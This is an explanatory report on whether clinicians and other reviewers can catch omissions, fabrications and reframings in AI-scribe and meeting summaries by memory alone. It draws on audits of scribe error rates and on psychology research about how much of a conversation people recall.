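# Can reviewers catch omissions in AI summaries of conversations they only remember?

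## What does it mean to check a summary against memory?

AI note-taking tools record a conversation, convert the speech into text and write a summary of it. In medicine they are called AI scribes or ambient scribes, because the software runs in the background while a doctor and a patient talk. Companies use similar tools for meetings, and social workers use them for conversations with the people in their care. The organisation expects a reviewer, someone who took part in the conversation, to read and correct the summary before it goes into a medical record, a case file or a set of minutes. People who were not in the room later act on that summary.

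Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes and found that in those written specifically about scribes, the clinician's check is the central safeguard against error. A reviewer can check the summary against an audio recording or transcript, which is slow but straightforward, or against her memory. If she relies on memory, she has to ask whether each line matches the conversation and whether she remembers anything important that the summary leaves out.

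### From the conversation to the approved text

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the process into five steps. A microphone records the conversation. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who is speaking. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the patient's record.

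In a pilot of one commercial scribe described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), clinicians usually had the draft less than a minute after they stopped the recording. The review can come much later, for instance at the end of a clinic session, after the clinician has seen several other patients. O´Kane and colleagues describe the clinician's role as changing from author to editor. She now starts from a finished and usually fluent text that neither she nor the patient wrote, instead of deciding what to write down from what she remembers.

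Medicine is the largest and best documented setting for these tools. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) estimates that about 30% of physician practices use AI scribes, and cites one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months. In British social work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found the tools in use at 85 local authorities, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CARE also mentions official records that contained erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts, which suggests how serious a missed error can be. The institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, and *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that their views on who was responsible for oversight varied widely.

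Other public bodies are adopting these tools too. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists Justice Transcribe and a tool for local councils called Minute among the transcription and summary tools in a UK government programme. For office meetings and calls, Microsoft offers Copilot, an assistant that works from recordings and transcriptions.

### What happens to the recording

A reviewer may rely on memory because the source record was deleted, because she can't access it, or because she never opens it. These situations need different remedies, but public discussion of AI scribes tends to focus on deletion.

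NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, as it stood in March 2026, lets an organisation keep only the summary once a professional has signed it off as accurate and adequate for its purpose. The organisation may then delete both the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The version last edited in June 2026 keeps the same rule. Atiku reports that NHS Scotland wants patient data from clinical sessions deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it, while guidance in the Canadian province of Manitoba tells clinics to set retention to 30 days.

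American hospitals seem to do much the same. In an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Goodman and Morgan argue that most US institutions, perhaps all of them, delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient-oriented summary of the article, gives fear of malpractice suits as the main reason, since hospitals keep the transcript long enough for editing but delete it before a lawyer would normally ask for it. Goodman and Morgan's estimate is an informed guess based on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, because hospitals have not been publishing their policies.

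Individual institutions have also disclosed short retention periods. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*). UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. All of these periods come from health care, and councils or employers may not follow them.

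A doctor who reviews her notes on the same day will therefore often be working while a source record still exists, though she may not be able to open it. Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts from Dragon Copilot, its widely used medical scribe, for up to 90 days. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says that nurses can read the transcript but cannot play back the audio. According to Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*, only the nurse who made the recording can read the transcript, and only for 48 hours after the recording is complete. A nurse who returns to a note on the third day has only her memory to check it against, although Microsoft may hold the full conversation for another twelve weeks.

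Patients are usually in an even weaker position. They have a right to see the finished note, but the physician Majid Afshar told *The New York Times* that they typically cannot get the audio or transcript. A patient who suspects an error in the note has to check it against memory from the start, unless they recorded the conversation themselves.

Some tools do keep the source record and let the reviewer use it. According to Microsoft's *Get oriented*, the general version of Dragon Copilot keeps the recordings, transcripts and notes from each patient visit together in a session. The vendor iScribe keeps recordings for 30 days and lets providers and approved clinic staff review them. Topaz and colleagues point to Amazon's HealthScribe, which attaches references to the transcript so that a clinician can trace a statement to its source. When reviewers must check from memory alone, it is thus because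 of legal, privacy and product decisions, not because the technology requires it.

There are also good reasons to delete recordings, which contain far more than a note does, including things that patients and their relatives never meant for the file. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) accept that prompt deletion protects privacy, but point out that deleting the audio immediately makes it impossible to verify the transcript later. Speech recognition makes mistakes, and a reviewer who compares the note with a faulty transcript will find that they agree. Misrai and colleagues propose restricting access to the audio for a short period, for instance until the clinician has validated the transcript, and then deleting it irreversibly. Vendors have no common standard, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation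 and interview study, calls for clearer policies on who can access recordings and transcripts and how long they are kept.

A reviewer with full access to the audio and transcript may not use them, and the rules seldom require her to. Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated text before it enters the record. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Atiku observes that neither specifies whether the clinician should compare the text with the audio, the transcript or her own memory. NHS England asks for a check every time, within a timeframe that allows for a "meaningful review", but does not specify how long that should be.

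Lack of time probably also leads many reviewers to rely on memory, even when the transcript is one click away. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent 4.5 minutes on average editing each draft. Playing back a 15-minute visit in full would take more than three times as long and use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. Once the organisation has deleted the source record, any later check, such as one prompted by a complaint six months later, has to rely on memory or other documents.

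### Fabrication, omission and reframing

Suppose a patient sees his doctor about dizziness. He tells her he skips his evening tablet because of the cost. She says the dizziness "might be" the inner ear. Neither mentions chest pain. An AI tool then produces a summary of the visit with three errors.

| In the conversation | In the summary | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions chest pain | "Denies chest pain" | Fabrication |
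| The patient skips his evening tablet because of the cost | Nothing | Omission |
| The doctor says the dizziness "might be" the inner ear | "Dizziness of inner-ear origin" | Reframing |

A **fabrication** is a statement in the summary about something that nobody said or that did not happen. Medical notes conventionally use "denies" for a patient's negative answer, so the line about chest pain implies that the doctor asked, and a colleague who reads it may decide not to ask again. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses the term "hallucinated compliance" for standard sections that a tool adds to a note even though nobody discussed or did what they describe. Such a line looks normal in a note about dizziness.

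Checking a summary against memory is harder when the software also draws on the patient's existing record. The summary may correctly list old diagnoses that nobody mentioned during the visit. The list is a fabrication only if the summary presents the diagnoses as something the patient said that day. A reviewer working from memory will have trouble telling these cases apart, because she remembers no discussion of the diagnoses in either.

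An **omission** is something a participant said that matters for the summary's purpose but is missing from the summary. The condition about purpose is essential because every summary leaves things out, as clinicians' own notes always have. Topaz and colleagues cite research on home nursing in which about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed never reached the electronic record. Some of those problems were outside the nurse's field or not serious enough to document, so it would be wrong to count them all as errors.

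If the doctor and her patient had also talked about the parking, the summary could leave that out without loss. If it leaves out the skipped tablet, the next doctor may think the treatment isn't working and raise the dose, when the patient's actual problem is that he cannot afford the tablets. In a letter that only confirms his next appointment, though, leaving it out would be legitimate. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) defines an omission as a case where the model leaves out "key information", and deciding what is "key" requires this kind of judgement. Two competent reviewers can disagree about that, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether anyone mentioned chest pain.

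A reader who knows nothing about the conversation can spot some omissions, such as a missing medication list in a kind of note that normally has one. If the note leaves out the skipped tablet, that reader has no such gap to notice, because the medication list can still name every tablet the doctor prescribed and look complete.

**Reframing** changes the certainty, emphasis, speaker or implication of something that was said. The doctor offered the inner ear as a possible cause, and the summary gives it as the cause. Anyone who relies on the note then has less reason to look for other explanations, perhaps including the tablets. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) describes other forms: a symptom the patient denied is recorded as present, a clinician's question becomes a fact the patient reported, or a relative's illness becomes the patient's own. Mistakes about the speaker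 count as reframing here because someone did say the words, though some authors list these mistakes as a separate category.

One sentence can contain more than one error. In a hypothetical case from Goodman and Morgan's article, a patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and does not get worse with movement. The AI note records musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The note reframes undiagnosed pain as a settled diagnosis and omits the details that might have led a doctor to think of shingles.

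### Recall, recognition and how to score a reviewer

Psychologists distinguish **free recall**, in which a person produces remembered content without seeing it, from **recognition**, in which she judges whether content in front of her was part of the conversation. When the doctor reads "denies chest pain", she only has to recognize whether the subject came up. The note doesn't mention the skipped tablet, so to notice the omission she has to produce that detail from memory, with whatever help the rest of the note gives her.

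Biro and colleagues apply this distinction to AI scribes and suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to identify. This is their interpretation of their error counts, and they did not measure anyone's memory. Reframing doesn't fit neatly into either task, because the doctor will recognise both the dizziness and the inner ear but still has to remember the words "might be" to see what is wrong.

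One measure of how well a reviewer does is the **detection rate**, the share of errors of a given kind that she notices. Suppose the doctor strikes out the line about chest pain and approves the rest. She has found one of the three errors, catching the only fabrication but missing the omission and the reframing. A reviewer could have a high overall rate and still never notice a missing fact, so it makes sense to report the rate separately for each kind of error. Calculating the rate also requires knowing how many errors there were to find, which a reviewer can't determine from memory alone.

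A **false alarm** occurs when the reviewer flags correct content as wrong or complete content as incomplete. The detection rate is easy to inflate if false alarms aren't counted, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every fabrication and every reframing, though she would still miss the tablet that the note left out. When there is no recording to check, a false alarm about missing content can also add an error to the record. The doctor may be sure that she told the patient to come back in two weeks, when she only meant to. If she adds the instruction to the note, she introduces a fabrication that the software had not made.

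## What do AI summaries of conversations get wrong, and how often?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where several groups have audited notes written by AI scribes. The audits found all three kinds of error, and omissions were the most common in most audits. Their numbers differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how the auditors counted errors.

### Three audits of medical scribes

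Biro and colleagues tested two popular commercial scribes. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's, with the scribe running. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents searched the drafts for errors, and two researchers sorted the errors into categories.

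They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, an average of almost three per note across all 44. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The product with the lower share had more irrelevant or misplaced text (25% of its errors, against 6%). Additions, the category closest to fabrication, made up only 4% and 11%. The study was small and used edited scripts. The residents had also just spoken the words they were checking, which probably made missing details easier to notice than they would be at the end of a clinic.

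*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes in ordinary clinical work. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to use a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. To measure omissions, a survey asked them whether the draft left out information they would have included without the AI.

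The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and fabrications (hallucinations) in 11.5%. In another 9.3% they found "accidental inclusions", where the scribe took something from the real conversation but got it wrong or attributed it to the wrong person. They considered most of the errors mild or moderate, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Fabrications were more often serious (9 of 41) than omissions (7 of 64), although in one of the worst errors the note left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The physicians typically rated the notes about four hours after the visit, largely from memory, so the 18% covers only the omissions they noticed.

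*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of the three audits. It tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations: 57 recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation, so there were 565 notes in all.

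AI models did most of the auditing. One model went through every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to check. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript and tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that survived were in 177 notes, 31.3% of all notes. Because several findings can describe the same mistake, the team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings in a random sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another. The team works for Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, but used none of its commercial products in the audit.

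Two of the three scribes wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point and could not, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. Other errors were just as concrete:

- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the medication list instead had nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
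- A patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", which is the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.
- A clinician proposed a thumb splint and took it back in the next breath, and the note recorded the splint as applied.

The test conditions probably inflated the total somewhat. The scribes had no access to patient records, and many hospital systems would have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

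None of these three audits shows whether AI notes are worse than the notes doctors write themselves. In a study described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardized visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, including on thoroughness. But the clinicians were writing for a study and may have taken more care than they would on a busy day. Quality ratings of this kind can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research on emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale were almost uncorrelated.

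### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one audit and 86% in another

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the census by Fox and colleagues, who compare this with the results of Biro and colleagues and two other audits. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribe platforms, and 76.3% of the errors they found were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts, and 86.3% of the errors they found were omissions.

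Part of the gap may be real. Scribes differ (Biro's two products were 29 points apart), and the newer ones may leave out less. But the result also depends on who decides what counts as an error, and Fox and colleagues measured part of that effect. They took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model judge every candidate again using the same note and transcript, changing only the instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. The new one was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

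The model accepted 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Every decision that changed went from rejection to acceptance. The table also includes results for the other company's model, which the team ran only with the strict instruction.

| Model and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
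|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Other company's model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Main model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore look mostly fine or almost all faulty. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's research team that saw a similar effect with its own product. The share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the team stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors.

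No level of strictness is objectively correct, but clinicians may be closer to the lenient end. The physician and the independent clinician who checked the census also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine errors. But they agreed with nearly everything they were shown, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever the models flagged.

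The experiment explains why audits find such different numbers of errors, but it explains much less of the difference in the share of omissions, which rose only from 22.3% to 28.2% when the model became lenient. Explaining the rest requires looking at how the auditors searched for omissions and what they accepted as proof.

An omission is harder to prove than a fabrication because it depends on a judgement about what belonged in the note. In the full census, 24.6% of candidate fabrications survived the attempt to refute them, but only 6.1% of candidate omissions did. If omissions had survived as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest category.

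The team had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. Of these, 26 were rejected because the missing fact was unimportant or not needed in that kind of note. In another 10, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who finds nothing under "Allergies" might well call that an omission, even if the allergy appears in a paragraph about something else.

The share of errors that were omissions also depended on the search method. Omissions were only 31.1% of the candidates in the 115-note sample, so even a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have found a share far below Biro's 54%. Of the 11 searches for specific kinds of error, one looked for missing facts and the other ten looked for problems in the existing text. Kernberg and colleagues instead had experts score each note against a list of key elements it should contain. Every absent element counted as an error, and they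 found 23.6 errors per case, compared with the roughly three per note that Biro and colleagues found. Nobody can write a similar list of everything a model might invent, so this method probably finds omissions more thoroughly than fabrications.

The broader human standard seems more useful for a reviewer who has to approve a note. She wants to know about any missing fact that she would have written down herself, even if a sceptic could dismiss it. The 54% to 86% figures are still a poor guide to how often she will encounter a missing fact, because they are shares of errors, not of notes.

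### Errors, notes and sentences

Suppose an AI scribe writes 100 notes, of which 20 omit an important fact and 20 others contain an invented one. Omissions are then half of all errors and affect 20% of the notes. If the vendor eliminates the inventions, omissions become 100% of the errors but still affect 20% of the notes. Omissions can therefore make up a high share of a tool's errors because it rarely invents facts, even if it doesn't often omit important ones.

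The table shows omissions in each audit relative to the denominator its auditors used. The 45% for Taylor and colleagues comes from their counts of 64 omissions among 142 reported errors.

| Audit | Share of errors | Share of notes | Share of transcript sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% | – | – |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | – | – |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | – | – |
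| Taylor and colleagues | 45% | 18% | – |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | 15.4% | – |
| Asgari and colleagues | – | – | 3.45% |

Taylor's physicians and Fox's models found omissions in a similar share of notes, but omissions made up almost twice as large a share of errors in one study as in the other. The agreement on notes may be partly coincidence, because the physicians reported what they noticed was missing, while the models had the transcript and rejected any finding they could produce an argument against.

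Error rates per sentence look much lower. In the audit by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. At that rate, a visit with 100 sentences would have three or four omissions on average. Because a transcript usually has far more sentences than the note, omissions probably outnumbered hallucinations by more than the roughly twofold difference in rates.

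### Meetings and everyday conversations

Meeting summaries often lack the conventional sections and fairly clear purpose of medical notes, and researchers first had to agree on what the errors were. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, reviewed the literature and sorted errors into types. They divide missing information, a category that draws on earlier research including Zou and colleagues (2023), into total omission, where a relevant topic is absent from the summary, and insufficient detail, where the summary mentions the topic but leaves out the substance of the discussion. They also found that some standard automatic metrics give higher scores to summaries that contain hallucinations, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of an accurate summary.

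For *What's Wrong?* (2024), Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp had people annotate 200 AI summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings. The annotators found total omissions in 81% of the summaries, partial omissions in 79% and hallucinations in 62%. These figures don't measure how often today's tools fail, because the researchers chose the sample to test error detection, deliberately included 31 error-free summaries, and used older models such as GPT-3.5.

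The summaries were also very short, averaging 117 words for meetings that averaged about 9,070. At that length a summary has to leave out nearly everything, so the annotators had to decide which omissions mattered. People can do this fairly consistently if they share a definition. In Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, annotators reached an agreement score of 0.83 on omissions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians seem to agree less about errors in medical notes. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors of various kinds were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a different but comparable scale.

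Newer research still finds omissions. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why meetings are hard to summarize. Important points are scattered across many speakers' turns, remarks often depend on something said much earlier, and different readers need different things from the same meeting. The team built a system that extracts individual facts from the transcript and then writes the summary from them. An AI evaluator scored how much omissions and hallucinations damaged the summaries, and the system lowered both scores by two points on a five-point scale. Because the scores measure damage, they can't be converted into a share of summaries with an omission.

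In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise 192 short text conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and human annotators checked the results. They found that 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one whole turn of the conversation. The share with an omission rises to 73.4% if any missing detail counts, but the researchers call that definition unrealistic for a summary. At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries, under a broad definition that includes swapped speakers, events in the wrong order and changed meanings, much of which this report counts as reframing.

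*Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) tested AI summaries of longer conversations, both casual chats and workplace discussions. The models summarised one stretch at a time, each equivalent to about five minutes of talk. When they saw only that stretch, their summaries covered 65% to 70% of its important remarks. When they also received everything said before, coverage of the current stretch fell to 39% for the shorter conversations and 13% for the longest. The models were small, so stronger tools may do considerably better, and the coverage figures rely on scoring by another AI model. Still, a tool with access to more of the conversation won't necessarily leave out less.

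### What is left out most often

AI medical notes are especially likely to omit the patient's own account and circumstances. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products on four simulated visits and found omissions with every product. The scribes most often left out details of how the current illness had developed and of the patient's social situation or lifestyle. One product repeatedly omitted new social information that was directly relevant to the patient's complaint. The earlier example, in which a patient skipped a tablet because of its cost, involves the same kind of detail.

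Three of the products left out relevant information about diet, but the researchers rated their notes good because the information might already be elsewhere in the patient's chart. A stricter auditor could have counted these omissions as failures.

Scribes also omit information that has an obvious place in a note. In the census by Fox and colleagues, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. These errors, which include false entries as well as omissions, occurred in 33 of the 142 consultations. In one case the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. After a consultation about suspected gastroenteritis, for instance, its note contained the advice but not the condition. The other two products made no errors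 of this kind, which suggests a problem with one product's note format rather than a general weakness of AI scribes.

Doctors who use AI scribes have also complained about missing discussions. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at a large American hospital system submitted through their scribe app. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication errors and 15.1% concerned poorly documented discussions, such as a conversation about the risks and benefits of surgery. Only 55 of 470 physicians left any comments, and they did so for fewer than 1% of visits. The comments therefore show which problems some doctors noticed and reported, but not how common those problems are.

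Ramnath and colleagues found that the summaries most often skipped turns in the middle of the conversation. They suggest that the model gave too much weight to the ending, while the opening was often just a greeting, which they did not count. Their conversations had at most 20 turns, so the pattern may not hold for an hour-long meeting.

Reasons seem to be harder to preserve than plain facts. Min and Song looked at remarks that make sense only with information from earlier in the conversation. When models had the whole history, their summaries supplied the missing person or thing in 36% of cases, but a missing cause or logical connection in only 21%. For example, a summary might correctly report that a team postponed a launch but omit the reason, which someone had explained half an hour earlier.

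Some omissions are by design. Kirstein and colleagues built a meeting summarization system that instructs the model to filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should..." and fillers such as "OK" and "Mm-hmm" when extracting facts. This makes sense if the summary is meant to record decisions. But people often raise objections tentatively, and a participant who did so might not find the objection in the summary.

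## How much of a conversation do the people in it remember?

People recall only a small part of a conversation, even twenty minutes later, but most of what they recall is right. A reviewer who remembers a remark can therefore usually trust that someone made it, but her sense that nothing is missing from the summary is much weaker evidence that it is complete. These findings come mostly from casual conversations in laboratories and need some adjustment before they apply to a doctor or a social worker.

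### How researchers score memory for a conversation

The experiments depend on a record of what was said, which a reviewer often lacks. Researchers record a conversation, transcribe it and divide the transcript into idea units. Later they ask the participants to recall as much as they can, divide the answers in the same way and look for matches with the transcript.

*Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) counts one student's remark that people from the same floor went to a pre-season hockey game a couple of weeks ago as three idea units: people went to something, it was a pre-season game, and it was a couple of weeks ago. The other student's reply, "Oh damn", is a fourth. Participants only have to get the gist right, so the student who said "Oh damn" got credit for later writing "Oh that's dope".

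The researchers then calculate two scores. **Completeness** is the share of the conversation's idea units that a person recalls, and **accuracy** is the share of the recalled idea units that match the conversation. Suppose a conversation contains 200 idea units and a participant writes down 50, of which 48 match the transcript. Her completeness is 24% (48 of 200) and her accuracy is 96% (48 of 50). Low completeness will cause a reviewer to overlook omissions, and low accuracy will cause her to raise false alarms.

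Both scores depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a match. In the 2024 study, two coders independently scored part of the data. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a participant had recalled an idea and 90% of the time on whether a recalled statement was accurate. But about four in five recalled statements were accurate, so the coders would often have agreed on accuracy by chance. After correction for chance, their agreement on accuracy was only moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were about whether a statement was a memory or the participant's own extrapolation.

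*Introducing MeMo* (Tsfasman, Dudzik and colleagues, 2024) describes small groups that discussed Covid-19 in three sessions over two weeks. After a discussion, each person wrote down what they remembered, then watched the recording and marked the moments they had in mind. Having participants mark the moments themselves helps when a vague memory could fit several of them, because an outside coder would have to ask which one the person meant.

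### Recall after minutes, days and weeks

For the 2024 study, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues brought 20 groups of three young adults into a laboratory. In each group, two people talked for five minutes while the third sat just as close and played chess on a laptop. They rotated until every pair had talked. The suggested topics were music, television and life in Nashville. Everyone then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and, without warning, had to write down all three conversations word for word, with ten minutes for each.

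The average conversation contained about 221 idea units. Speakers recalled 29.8% of what they had said, the people they were talking to recalled 22.9% of it, and the chess players recalled 12.1%. Individual participants recalled between 7% and 44% of their conversation. People recalled ideas from early in a conversation more often than later ones.

Someone who spends most of a meeting answering email is probably more like the chess players than the speakers, yet may still have to approve the minutes. The chess players' recall was poor, although one of them recalled 38% of a conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of not taking part in the conversation.

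Most earlier studies found that people remembered even less. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues review several of them, including Benoit and Benoit (1988), with a seven-minute delay, and Ross and Sicoly (1979), with a delay of three to four days. *Understanding Differences in Conversational Memory* (Humphreys, 2003) describes research by Stafford and colleagues in which participants recalled 10% of a conversation after five to ten minutes and 4% after a month.

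The most useful study of a longer delay is *MEMCONS* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2023). A "memcon" is a memorandum of a conversation, the kind of note an official writes straight after a meeting. In each of 21 pairs, only one person wrote a memorandum soon after the conversation, and a week later both tried to recall what was said.

| Study | Delay | Own statements | Partner's statements | Whole conversation |
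|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | 5–10 minutes | – | – | 10% |
| Benoit and Benoit | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% | – |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues (2024) | About 20 minutes | 29.8% | 22.9% | – |
| Ross and Sicoly | 3–4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% | – |
| *MEMCONS* | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% | 18% (memorandum writers), 13% (partners) |
| Stafford and colleagues | 1 month | – | – | 4% |

The table doesn't show how fast people forget, because the studies used different conversations and procedures. Ross and Sicoly's participants recalled less after a few days than those in *MEMCONS* did after a week, and half of the *MEMCONS* participants had written memoranda. Clinicians often review a draft a few hours after the visit, but none of these studies tested a delay of that length.

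Memoranda that people wrote just after a conversation contained only 24% of its idea units and were 91% accurate, according to Somers in *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*. A week later, the writers recalled more than their partners, but no more accurately. Both partners recalled the same idea in only 4.7% of cases. This overlap can also help to estimate how many omissions nobody has noticed.

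The writers recalled 46% of the ideas they had put in the memorandum and 9% of those they had left out. Some of that gap presumably arises because people write down what is memorable anyway. The difference between the writers' 18% and their partners' 13% is much smaller, but it is a better guide to the effect of writing.

A doctor who writes her own notes produces the content from memory, roughly as the memorandum writers did. With an AI scribe she no longer has to, so she may remember less of the visit a week later. Editing the scribe's draft might have some of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test that.

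### Whose words people remember

In most of these studies, people remembered their own words better than their partner's. *Vanderbilt Peabody faculty receive NSF grant to study how conversation shapes memory* (Somers, 2025) quotes Brown-Schmidt as saying that people "tend to remember best what they say themselves in conversation". The usual explanation is that producing a sentence takes more mental work than hearing one and leaves a stronger memory.

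However, Benoit and Benoit found that people recalled their partner's statements slightly better than their own, and Humphreys reports that Stafford and colleagues also found better recall of the partner's statements. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, suggest that people making small talk may consider some of their own remarks too trivial to write down. If so, people should more reliably recall their own words better than their partner's when the conversation has some substance.

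How much people remember also depends on the kind of remark. Brown-Schmidt, Andreoli and colleagues (2025), in *Memory for assertions, questions and answers in unscripted conversation*, reanalyzed the *MEMCONS* data, separating questions, answers and unprompted assertions. People recalled questions and answers better than assertions. They also recalled their own assertions better than their partner's, but this difference was smaller and uncertain for questions, and there was no sign of it for answers.

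This suggests that people are especially likely to forget what someone else tells them without being asked. For example, if a patient skips his evening tablet because of the cost, his doctor is more likely to remember this if she asked whether he takes all his tablets than if he mentioned it in passing. Ha and colleagues found that AI scribes often leave out details of a patient's social situation and lifestyle. Patients probably mention many of these details without being asked, so doctors may often forget the same remarks that the scribe omits. However, this is an extrapolation from free conversation between pairs of volunteers, and a doctor who listens for such details may remember them better.

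Knowing the other person well doesn't seem to help people remember a conversation. In Humphreys's study of 144 pairs, people recalled a larger share of a five-minute conversation with a stranger than of one with a close friend. Whether the two agreed or disagreed made no significant difference.

### Trivial and important remarks

All the percentages so far count "Oh damn" as much as "I can't afford the tablets", though a reviewer doesn't need to remember the first. A reviewer who recalls 20% or 30% of the idea units could in principle remember everything important, or miss the one fact the next doctor needs.

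An older study shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999), 24 mothers interviewed their children about a play session the mothers had not seen. These conversations were closer to a medical or social work interview than a chat about music is, because one person was trying to learn from the other what had happened. The interviews lasted a little over 20 minutes. Three or four days later, the mothers had to recall them in as much detail as possible.

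The mothers recalled about 5% of everything that they and their children had said. Many of the utterances in these conversations were empty ("OK", "That's good"), and about a quarter were off topic, often attempts to make the child behave. When the researchers counted only distinct details about the play session, the mothers recalled 35%. When the researchers asked directly which activities the child had talked about, the mothers recalled 66%, but an answer as vague as "There was something about play dough" received full credit.

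Mothers sometimes left out even a striking event. During the play session, a man walked in looking for his fire hat and asked for his favourite crayon back. Twelve mothers learned about him only after prompting from the researchers, and just six of those twelve mentioned him in free recall.

Research on patients comes closer to testing memory of the content that matters in a medical note. For *Factors associated with patient recall of key information in ambulatory specialty care* (2018), Laws, Lee and colleagues recorded 189 visits to heart and kidney clinics and listed the decisions and recommendations in each. About a week later, they phoned the patients, asked what they remembered and then prompted them about anything they had not mentioned. Patients recalled 49% of the items accurately without help, another 36% after a prompt, and the remaining 15% wrongly or not at all.

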